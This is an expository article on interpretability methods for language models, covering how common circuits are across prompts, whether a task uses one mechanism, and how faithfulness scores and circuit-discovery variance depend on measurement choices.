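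To estimate the share of the population with the effect, γ, suppose for now that the test detects everyone who has it. The test also gives a false positive for a fraction α of those who don't. If k of n people test positive, then:

k/n = γ + (1 − γ)α

Solving for γ gives the estimate:

γ = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

With 32 positives out of 50 and α = 0.05, the estimated share is 0.62. Ince and colleagues calculate a 96% probability that the share is between 0.47 and 0.76.

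The individuals don't have to be people. Ince and colleagues suggest applying the method to single neurons, and it can be applied to prompts in the same way. Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts for a mechanism and detects it in 60, with a false positive rate of 5%:

γ = (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.58

About 58 of the prompts have the mechanism, and two of the other 42 test positive by chance. The average effect alone would not show this.

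The estimate depends on how often the test detects a mechanism that is present. The test could miss a mechanism that the model uses if, for example, later components compensate for the ablated one. If the detection rate, or power, is β, the denominator becomes β − α. A test that finds the mechanism in 80% of the prompts that have it would imply a true share of 0.55/0.75, or 0.73. Researchers rarely know β, so it's safer to treat 0.58 as a lower bound.

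The method also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is hard to justify when they come from templates, because the model is likely to treat prompts from the same template alike. The table shows how much these assumptions matter when 60 of 100 prompts test positive.

| Assumption | Estimated share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every case detected, 100 independent prompts | 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 |
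| 80% of cases detected, 100 independent prompts | 0.73 | 0.61–0.86 |
| Every case detected, ten templates with ten prompts each, and prompts from the same template always give the same result | 0.58 | 0.26–0.90 |

In the last row, the researcher effectively has ten observations instead of 100. If all 100 prompts came from a single template, the estimate would apply only to that template, even if the interval were narrow. Writing more templates would help more than filling the same ones with more names.

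Researchers also need a different way to handle false positives in networks. A person's responses vary from trial to trial, so researchers can test whether that person's effect is larger than chance would produce. A network has no such variation between runs. Researchers can instead compare the effect of ablating a head with the effects of ablating randomly chosen heads on the same prompt, and count the prompt as positive only if the effect exceeds 95% of them. They can also choose a minimum size, such as a drop of 1 in the logit difference, and count the prompts that exceed it. If they measure the drop exactly, there are no false positives to correct for, and the estimate is 60%. But this only estimates how often ablation has a large effect, and a large effect can have causes other than the proposed mechanism.

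Li and Subramani's method already uses a rough prevalence rule by keeping the components that appear in at least half of 1,000 per-prompt circuits. Its weakness is the fixed cutoff. If a model used one route on 60% of prompts and another on 40%, the method would keep the first and discard the second. Reporting the percentage of circuits that contain each component would preserve both, and checking which components appear together would show that the two routes are separate.

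### Tracing one prompt at a time

Interpretability's closest equivalent to scanning one person for hours is probably the attribution graph, a detailed map of how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used these graphs to study the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using a much larger set of units called features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

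To build a graph, they ran the prompt through the original model and recorded where each attention head attended and how the transcoder's outputs differed from those of the real MLP blocks. They then replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoder, added these differences back in, and held the attention fixed. This made one feature's influence on another equal to the first feature's activity times a weight, so each feature's input could be divided exactly into contributions from earlier features. The graph shows the features and these contributions. The researchers removed the weaker ones, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting account by changing the features' activity in the original model.

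In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

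Features come from a transcoder, a second network that only approximates the model, so the step could in principle be a product of the transcoder. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the case study on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activity.

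Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, a graph captured only part of what the model was doing. They presented their examples as evidence that certain mechanisms exist, and did not claim that the model uses the same mechanisms on other prompts.

Their graphs also can't show why an attention head attends to one word instead of another, because the method holds attention fixed. This would be a serious gap for the sentence about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so a graph could show "Mary" being copied to the output without showing why it was copied instead of "John".

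The low success rate makes it hard to estimate how common a mechanism is. Suppose a researcher makes graphs for 100 prompts, can interpret 25 of them, and finds a certain mechanism in 15 of those 25, or 60%. The other 75 prompts might all use the mechanism or might never use it, so the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. The readable graphs could also be unrepresentative, because they may well come from prompts that the model handles in a simple way.

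Researchers who use tracing methods can still average over prompts. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as something that can vary with the input. But when they studied how Llama makes verbs agree with their subjects, they averaged each neuron's attribution score over 300 pairs of sentences before choosing which neurons to include. With about 200 neurons, the circuit was almost perfectly faithful on average over 40 new pairs. Researchers can instead cluster prompts by their circuits and average within each cluster.

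### From single cases to general statements

The main objection to studying individuals first is that even many single cases don't justify a general conclusion. Ten detailed brain maps, for example, describe only the ten people scanned. Ince and colleagues quote advice from the Society for Neuroscience that effects found within participants support claims about those participants, not about the population they come from.

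Estimates of prevalence answer this objection in principle, but they are imprecise when samples are small. If seven people out of ten have a patch of the salience network in an unexpected place, the 95% interval for its prevalence in the population runs from about 35% to 93%. Ten people are also far too few to link such features to traits, because a correlation would have to reach 0.63 to be significant. Seghier and Price accept that studying differences between people requires many observations from many individuals.

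Some projects now combine detailed maps of individuals with large samples. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* presents 53,273 individual network maps from scans of more than 9,900 people. The researchers combined the maps to find areas that belong to the same network in nearly everyone. Using those areas instead of regions from a group average made associations between brain measures and executive function (skills such as planning and self-control) more reproducible. Longer scans of large samples also provide both individual detail and scale. For language models, computing circuits for thousands of prompts is much cheaper than scanning thousands of people, but interpreting attribution graphs still takes a lot of human work.

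Grouping individuals also adds choices that can affect the result. In *A critique of functional localisers* (2006), Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued that localisers can be unnecessary and can bias or restrict what a study finds. The language localiser, for example, takes its broad search areas from a map that combines many people, so it still depends on group data. It also selects the top 10% of voxels in each area, even in someone whose brain doesn't respond to language there. To guard against this, researchers can choose the voxels with one run of the task and measure their response in another. They can also vary the cutoff, as Wolna and colleagues did when they replaced their top 20% with the top 10% and got similar regions.

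Researchers who group prompts have to decide how high a connection's score must be to include it in a circuit, and how similar two circuits must be to count as one mechanism. If they keep splitting the prompts, they will eventually get groups that look uniform by chance. In the extreme case, each prompt is its own group, and the groups are useless for predicting how the model will process a new prompt.

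Researchers usually guard against spurious groups by forming the groups on some prompts and testing them on others. If the groups are real, a group's average circuit should work better on new prompts in that group than the average circuit over all prompts does. The researcher has to assign the new prompts to groups without looking at how well each circuit performs on them, since picking the best of several circuits afterwards would give the groups an unfair advantage.

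Averaging over a whole task is a choice about grouping too, because it puts every prompt that fits the task's definition into one group.

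## Does a model use one mechanism for one task?

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts for one task and computes an attribution score for three attention heads on each prompt.

| Head | Prompts 1–50 | Prompts 51–100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging the scores across prompts and keeping the top two heads gives A and B, which the model never uses on the same prompt. This drops C, the only head the model uses on every prompt. Choosing the top two heads for each prompt separately would give A and C for half of the prompts and B and C for the rest.

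Checking faithfulness catches part of the error. If the scores are additive, the heads contribute 1.4 on every prompt, and A and B recover 1.0 of that, or 71%. A researcher who wants at least 80% would add C and reach 100%, but the circuit would then have three heads when no prompt uses more than two. A transfer test, which measures a circuit's faithfulness on different prompts from those used to find it, would reveal the two routes. The circuit of A and C recovers everything on the first 50 prompts but only 0.4/1.4, or 29%, on the others.

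The scores don't show what heads A and B do. The model arguably has one mechanism with interchangeable parts if both heads copy a name to the output, but it has two mechanisms if A copies a name and B looks up a memorised fact.

### Circuits for 3,000 prompts

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such differences in indirect object identification. They wrote 15 templates and used each with two name orders, putting the correct name either first ("When Mary and John went to the store") or second ("When John and Mary went to the store"). Each combination had 100 prompts, for a total of 3,000. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly.

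Unlike attribution graphs, the single-run method of Franco and colleagues explains why a head attends where it does. It also records what passes along each connection. A head computes how much one position in the text attends to another by comparing their contents through a matrix. Franco and colleagues split this matrix into pairs of directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into independent parts. Anything an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal, and each connection in the finished circuit is labeled with its direction.

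The researchers then computed the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits and merged the most similar ones, step by step, into groups. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by template and showed little split by name order, although the two models are similar in size and design. In Gemma-2 2B, name order and template both had a weak influence, and circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than circuits from the whole dataset.

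The groups were more distinct when the comparison included the direction labels than when it covered only the components or only the connections. Much of the variation therefore lies in what the same parts pass to each other rather than in which parts the model uses.

Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit most similar to the others in it. In GPT-2 small, some heads received nearly identical signals in the representative circuits for the two name orders. In other cases, a similar signal went to a different head in each circuit. One name mover head copied the right name in both circuits but received quite different signals in each.

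The researchers used a language model to label the signals, and the labels suggest why the circuit differs with the order of the names. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching mark at the end of the sentence, and the name mover head attends to the name because the marks match. When the right name comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong person, so the circuit relies on more general marks of position and structure. But in a test, only 63% of the labels in GPT-2 small fit the text that produces the signal better than they fit random text. The explanation is a plausible hypothesis, and it rests on one representative circuit for each order.

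### One circuit for two tasks

If a task's prompts used different mechanisms, the standard recipe might not reveal it. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two clearly different tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists several boxes and their contents, and the model has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only addition prompts, only entity-binding prompts, or half of each.

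| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both, at least as well as the circuits made for them. It mostly combines the two, with 28% of its connections appearing in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. Each circuit contains 5% of Llama's roughly one million connections, or about 50,000, which is more than enough for two mechanisms.

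The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with their main attribution method. It also held when the mixture was uneven. In GPT-2 small, they mixed two tasks, indirect object identification and continuing repeated sequences. Once indirect object identification made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful as a circuit made for that task alone.

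With a cruder attribution method, two of nine combinations behaved differently. In one, the two single-task circuits already worked on each other's task to some degree, so there was little to combine. In the other, the circuit found from a mixture of addition and entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore either blend two mechanisms or lose one of them. Because faithfulness can be high when two mechanisms are blended, a high score can't show that a task's prompts share a mechanism.

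### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens within a single task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item while keeping the relation between input and output the same. Indirect object identification, for example, had versions with three people instead of two, with a distracting extra clause, and with labels such as "Person X" in place of names. They found a circuit using 600 prompts from one version and tested it on 200 prompts from another.

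They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the target version's own circuit by more than chance would explain. To set that margin, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's faithfulness varied. The median margin was 5.6 percentage points. The table counts pairs of versions, with each model counted separately.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
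|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But this total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounted for three-quarters of the pairs because it had the most versions.

Rai and colleagues regard only the seven pairs in the last column as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them are the same comparison between names and labels such as "Person X", which failed in all three models. Another three involve questions about the last of eight boxes. The seventh compares the version with three people to the version with the extra clause.

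Even these failures are partial. The median faithfulness of the 14 transferred circuits, two from each of the seven pairs, is about 0.75. When the researchers tested a circuit on a different task, the median was 0.25. One of the 14 circuits reached 0.92 but still counts as a failure because the target version's own circuit reached 0.98. The versions in these pairs seem to share much, but not all, of their mechanism.

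The 86 pairs that transfer in only one direction are harder to interpret. One mechanism might contain the other, or the two might be distinct but overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. But the circuit for the eighth box worked well on questions about the first. Overlap fell steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring boxes to 0.41 for the first and the eighth, with no obvious point where one mechanism ends and another begins.

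In Franco and colleagues' study, GPT-2 small's circuits divided by the order of the two names. The two orders are also among the pairs that transfer in only one direction. Rai and colleagues tested this pair with both exact ablation of each connection and fast estimates, and the exact results are clearer.

| Circuit found on prompts where the right name comes | Faithfulness where it comes first | Faithfulness where it comes second |
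|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Second | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Only the second circuit is enough for both orders. The two orders lead to different circuits, but these don't look like two separate mechanisms of equal standing. This would fit Franco and colleagues' account if the "second item" marks add to the more general ones rather than replace them. A circuit found where the right name comes first would then lack the additional part.

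### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, then running the standard recipe on each group. In the example of heads A, B and C, this would give one circuit with A and C and another with B and C. Their own way of forming the groups has four steps:

1. Compute every connection's attribution score on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs.
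3. Compress these marks, which can run to a million per prompt, into 20 numbers using principal component analysis.
4. Sort the prompts into groups with similar numbers using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, the method put prompts from only one task in each group, but it found more groups than tasks. In GPT-2 small, it divided prompts from two tasks into seven groups, which only partly matched the versions of the tasks.

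Within a task, the researchers set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic choice produced too many. For the seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction, the method put the two versions into different groups. All of the indirect object identification prompts and 87–99% of the entity binding prompts landed in a group dominated by one version, compared with 50% under random assignment.

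The circuits for these groups were less clear-cut. In four of the seven cases, different groups' circuits covered different versions, and a fifth case showed this pattern more weakly. Random groups produced a similar boundary in two of the seven cases. For the pairs that transferred one way or both ways, grouping by attribution was not consistently better than grouping at random.

The method can therefore separate the clearest cases, but only if the researcher already knows how many versions there are, which they would not know with an ordinary dataset. The method also groups prompts by which connections score highly, so it could separate prompts whose circuits look different even if the model processes them in the same way. For these reasons, Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses and test each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts.

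### Attention heads and neurons give opposite answers

How much circuits overlap depends on the size of the parts they are built from. Li and Subramani built two kinds of circuit for the same tasks, one from attention heads and MLP blocks and the other from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. In their main analysis, a prompt's circuit was the top-scoring 10% of parts, and a task's circuit was the parts that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

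The study measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the average drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating another task's circuit, in percentage points. The study used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

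| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse (median) | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

We can't safely conclude from the column for heads and blocks that all six tasks share one mechanism, or from the column for neurons that nearly every prompt has its own.

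Heads and MLP blocks are reused so often partly because there are so few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of these parts, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the parts has 23. In the Gemma models' task circuits found with integrated gradients, more than 90% of the parts were MLP blocks. If circuits consisted entirely of MLP blocks, any two would share at least 20 of their 23 parts, whatever the prompts were about. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

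Heads and blocks that are reused aren't always important, either. On a Boolean logic task, the same ones kept recurring, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. Heads and blocks were task-specific mainly for addition. When Li and Subramani ablated the parts that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

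Chance may partly explain why so few neurons are reused. Ten per cent of a model's neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000 per prompt, and many of these probably have tiny effects and are included by chance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because neurons were also reused much less than heads and blocks in smaller circuits. The few neurons that do recur tend to matter, since ablating them damages their own task far more than other tasks. The exception was indirect object identification, where ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged, which is less surprising because the best-known circuit for that task consists entirely of attention heads.

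Studying features, the units in attribution graphs, instead of neurons made little difference in Gemma 2 2B. Features were about as specific as neurons and were reused only slightly more.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the strongest reason not to infer a new mechanism from every new circuit. They kept the task and the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. In their main task, the prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target, whether the words are common or rare.

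The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training data. They matched the bands for word length and added a control set drawn from all four. They studied five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found three circuits for each set of words in each model, using newly drawn prompts each time, for a total of 75 circuits. To find each circuit, they went through the connections one at a time and discarded each one whose removal barely changed the output, instead of ranking connections by an average score.

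Two circuits for the same band differed almost as much as two circuits for different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike in all five models, by 0.01 to 0.03. This difference is statistically reliable but very small compared with the variation from one extraction to the next.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered to the computation. They started with the connections found in all five sets of words and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other sets by 81–97% as much as on the set they came from. Connections specialised for rare words would have done little for common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

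They also took the model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

Makou and colleagues explain these results by redundancy. If several connections in a model can do the same job, a method that discards unnecessary ones will keep some and drop others, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. In the largest model, the connections common to all five sets recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, apparently because different extractions had kept different routes. The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. When they kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared set, and not just the selected ones, its accuracy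 rose by 85 percentage points.

A method that never finds different mechanisms would produce the same result, so the researchers built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small networks on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the network should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore most of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

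| | Two routes, known to differ | Bands of word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap under the same condition | 0.79 | 0.39–0.79 |
| Overlap under different conditions | 0.21 | 0.37–0.76 |
| Gain on other conditions, relative to own | −6% | 81–97% |

The method detected the difference in all six, which makes the result for word frequency much more convincing. However, the small networks had two sharply separated routes, and a large language model's mechanisms may be more entangled.

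A smaller test of subject-verb agreement gave the same general result. Connections specific to one band helped 94–99% as much on the other bands as on their own. The advantage on their own band was reliable in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

In the copying task, all five models had a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. It disappeared when Makou and colleagues set the ablated activity to zero, but that intervention left the three largest models near chance, so this is weak evidence about those three. They also found that the models settled on their answer later for rare words (about 78–90% of the way through their layers) than for common ones (about 61–72%).

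### How far the results conflict

The studies mostly changed different things about the prompts.

| Study | What changed between prompts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and template | Overlap between circuits, and the signals they carry |
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, difficulty, position, kind of item | Transfer |
| Li and Subramani | Individual examples, and whole tasks | Overlap and ablation |
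| Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Overlap, transfer and swapped internal states |

Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps of a copying task unchanged. Changing the order of the names moves the information that decides the answer, so a rule such as "choose the second name" stops working. A model could therefore use one mechanism for all word frequencies and still treat the two name orders differently. Makou and colleagues also make this distinction. They argue that differences between circuits don't establish separate mechanisms on their own, but leave open that some differences are meaningful.

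Their objection does apply to the groups found by Franco and colleagues, who compared circuits but did not test whether a circuit from one group works on another group's prompts. Rai and colleagues' results support the objection. Pairs of circuits that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, and pairs that transferred one way had 0.55. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same version's prompts had 0.58. Pairs that failed both ways had a lower overlap, 0.45, but some interchangeable circuits overlapped even less. The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of 0.36, yet each did as well on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts.

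Failed transfer is better evidence, because it shows that a circuit lacks something the other prompts need. It doesn't show what is missing, which may be part of a mechanism that both sets of prompts use. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Under a rule like Rai and colleagues', this could count as transfer in one direction. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since their circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

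That explanation doesn't apply directly to Rai and colleagues' circuits, which all had the same number of connections. But if one version of a task needs more connections than another, a fixed number will leave out more of the connections that version needs. Their margin for chance also ignores variation from one extraction to the next, because they resampled the test prompts but kept each circuit fixed. This may matter little, because Makou and colleagues' repeated circuits for the same band worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. However, Makou and colleagues used a different extraction method, and nobody has made the same check for the seven pairs that failed both ways.

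Successful transfer can also mislead. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of addition and entity binding worked on both tasks because it contained two mechanisms. This is less of a worry for the word-frequency results, because most of those circuits came from a single band and were unlikely to include a mechanism used only for another band. Swapping internal states also provided evidence that doesn't depend on the circuits.

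The two accounts could both be true of the same connections. Makou and colleagues recorded whether a connection belonged to a circuit, but not which signal passed along it or at which position in the text. Franco and colleagues found that a head can perform the same function while responding to different signals. A transfer test that preserves whole connections would preserve both signals and would not distinguish between them. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on what the researcher wants to know. The difference is unimportant for predicting which head to ablate, but it may matter most for predicting how the model will respond to a rewritten sentence.

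Averaging can still work when a model uses several mechanisms for one task. Rai and colleagues note that earlier work found that models recall facts by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms. If every prompt uses the same combination, an average describes it correctly. Averaging goes wrong when the combination changes from prompt to prompt, as it does for heads A and B.

A researcher can always restore the rule of one mechanism per task by dividing the task. If questions about the first box and the eighth need different circuits, they can count as two tasks. But then the researcher has to know where to divide before averaging, and the evidence so far gives only rough guidance. Averaging over prompts that differ in word frequency seems safe, at least for copying and verb agreement. Averaging over prompts that differ in the position of the answer or the kind of label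 is not, and a researcher writing templates might vary these details, or hold them fixed, without much thought.

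## Does an average score predict what happens on one prompt?

A circuit that reproduces a model's average behaviour on a task can differ greatly from the model on a particular prompt, even if the model uses one mechanism for every prompt. For example, the empty model, with everything ablated, might have a logit difference of zero on each of three prompts.

| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Faithfulness |
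|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Prompt 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −3.0 |

The usual formula adds up the effects across prompts before dividing, which gives 7.4/8.2, or 0.90, so by this measure the circuit reproduces nine-tenths of the model's behaviour. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the three results gives −0.33, which would make the circuit worse than a model with everything ablated.

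The two figures differ because they weight the prompts differently. With Qᵢ for the full model's effect on prompt i and Φᵢ for the circuit's faithfulness on that prompt:

pooled faithfulness = (Q₁Φ₁ + Q₂Φ₂ + Q₃Φ₃) / (Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃)

Prompts 1 and 2 each get 49% of the weight, and prompt 3 gets 2%. A pooled score therefore barely reflects prompts on which the model only slightly prefers one answer.

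### How the measurement changes the score

In an early check of faithfulness scores, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification, with its often-repeated score of 87%. They kept the circuit and changed details of the test:

- Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
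- Replacing activity with values from one other prompt, instead of an average over many, generally lowered it.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only the positions outside the circuit, also lowered it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero.

The order of averaging also mattered. Dividing first and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than pooling, the reverse of the example. This happens when a circuit recovers a larger share of the effect on prompts where the full model's effect is small, whereas in the example it recovers a smaller share on those prompts. So neither order always gives the lower, more cautious score.

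Even with one fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Scores were also consistently higher when the correct name came second, which fits the later finding that GPT-2 small's per-prompt circuits fall into groups according to name order.

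Part of the problem is that the ablation helps to define the task, so two different circuits can both be correct, each for a different question. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, which means the correct circuit is known too. The network computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position in the text. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so under this ablation the circuit can leave the connection out.

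### Ordinary sentences on which a circuit fails

A researcher can also search for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits. The first is the circuit for indirect object identification. The second completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a small four-layer model, predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function will describe next.

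They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the circuit's next-token probabilities were from the full model's. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. At a divergence of d, tokens that are likely under the full model are typically less likely under the circuit by a factor of eᵈ. The table gives the results for a million pairs of an original and a corrupted prompt, matched as in the original studies.

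| Circuit | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameter | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

For the indirect object circuit, the mean corresponds to a factor of 1.8 and the worst case to a factor of nearly 7,000. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's main test, the corrupted prompt could have a different place and object as well as different names. The mean for this circuit rose to 5.15 in that test, but the test is stricter than the standard the circuit's discoverers used.

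The worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 small correctly ranked "Stephen" first, but the circuit ranked "Jacob" first by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst prompts listed for the matched test, the model was right and the circuit's top answer was the name it should have ruled out.

In eight of the ten, the gift was a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears, but they didn't identify those parts. The other two prompts involved a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

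The circuit for later years did much better. Even on its ten worst prompts in the matched test, its top answer was always a valid year. So a circuit's average score can be a good guide to single prompts, but we can't tell from the average alone whether it is.

### Changing the prompts used to find the circuit

While these tests ran a fixed circuit on different prompts, Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts from which they built the circuit. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

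In one test, they resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They also drew new prompts from a generator and paraphrased existing ones. The table averages their results for the five combinations of model and task they tested in all three ways.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
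|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.43 | 38% |
| New prompts from a generator | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Rephrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, even though the particular connections depend on the sample. But resampling only repeats and omits prompts, while rephrasing replaces all of them, so it is odd that resampling changed the circuits more. The outputs of the circuits from resampled data also differed from the model's much more often, so the underlying datasets may differ, and the rows are only roughly comparable.

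The overlaps also depend on the size of the circuits. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, resampling gave a perfect overlap of 1.00, but the circuit had only one connection. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ranking connections by total score gave a circuit of seven connections, and ranking them by median score gave a circuit of six. The two circuits shared only two connections. In GPT-2 small, switching from total to median score made no difference to a circuit of 20 connections.

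The last column is more useful for predicting what happens on single prompts. For indirect object identification with resampled data, the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 11% of prompts in GPT-2 small and 66% in Llama-3.2-1B. The 66% figure doesn't rule out a better circuit for Llama, because circuits this small may leave out too much of the larger model.

### A more stable way to score connections

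*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes with a new sample of prompts from the same source. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded but keep their meaning. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness differs from prompt to prompt.

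They trace part of the resampling variance to the way integrated gradients scores a connection. With g for the gradient at each of K steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and a for the connection's activity, the score is the average gradient times the total change in activity:

integrated gradients = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

Every step gets the same weight, although the activity may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in activity during that step:

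conductance = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose a connection's activity rises by 3 in a first step, where the gradient is 0, and by 1 in a second step, where the gradient is 1. The output changes by 1. Conductance multiplies each rise by its own gradient and gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, while integrated gradients multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks connections correctly by the size of their effects when those effects add up, whereas integrated gradients sometimes ranks them incorrectly.

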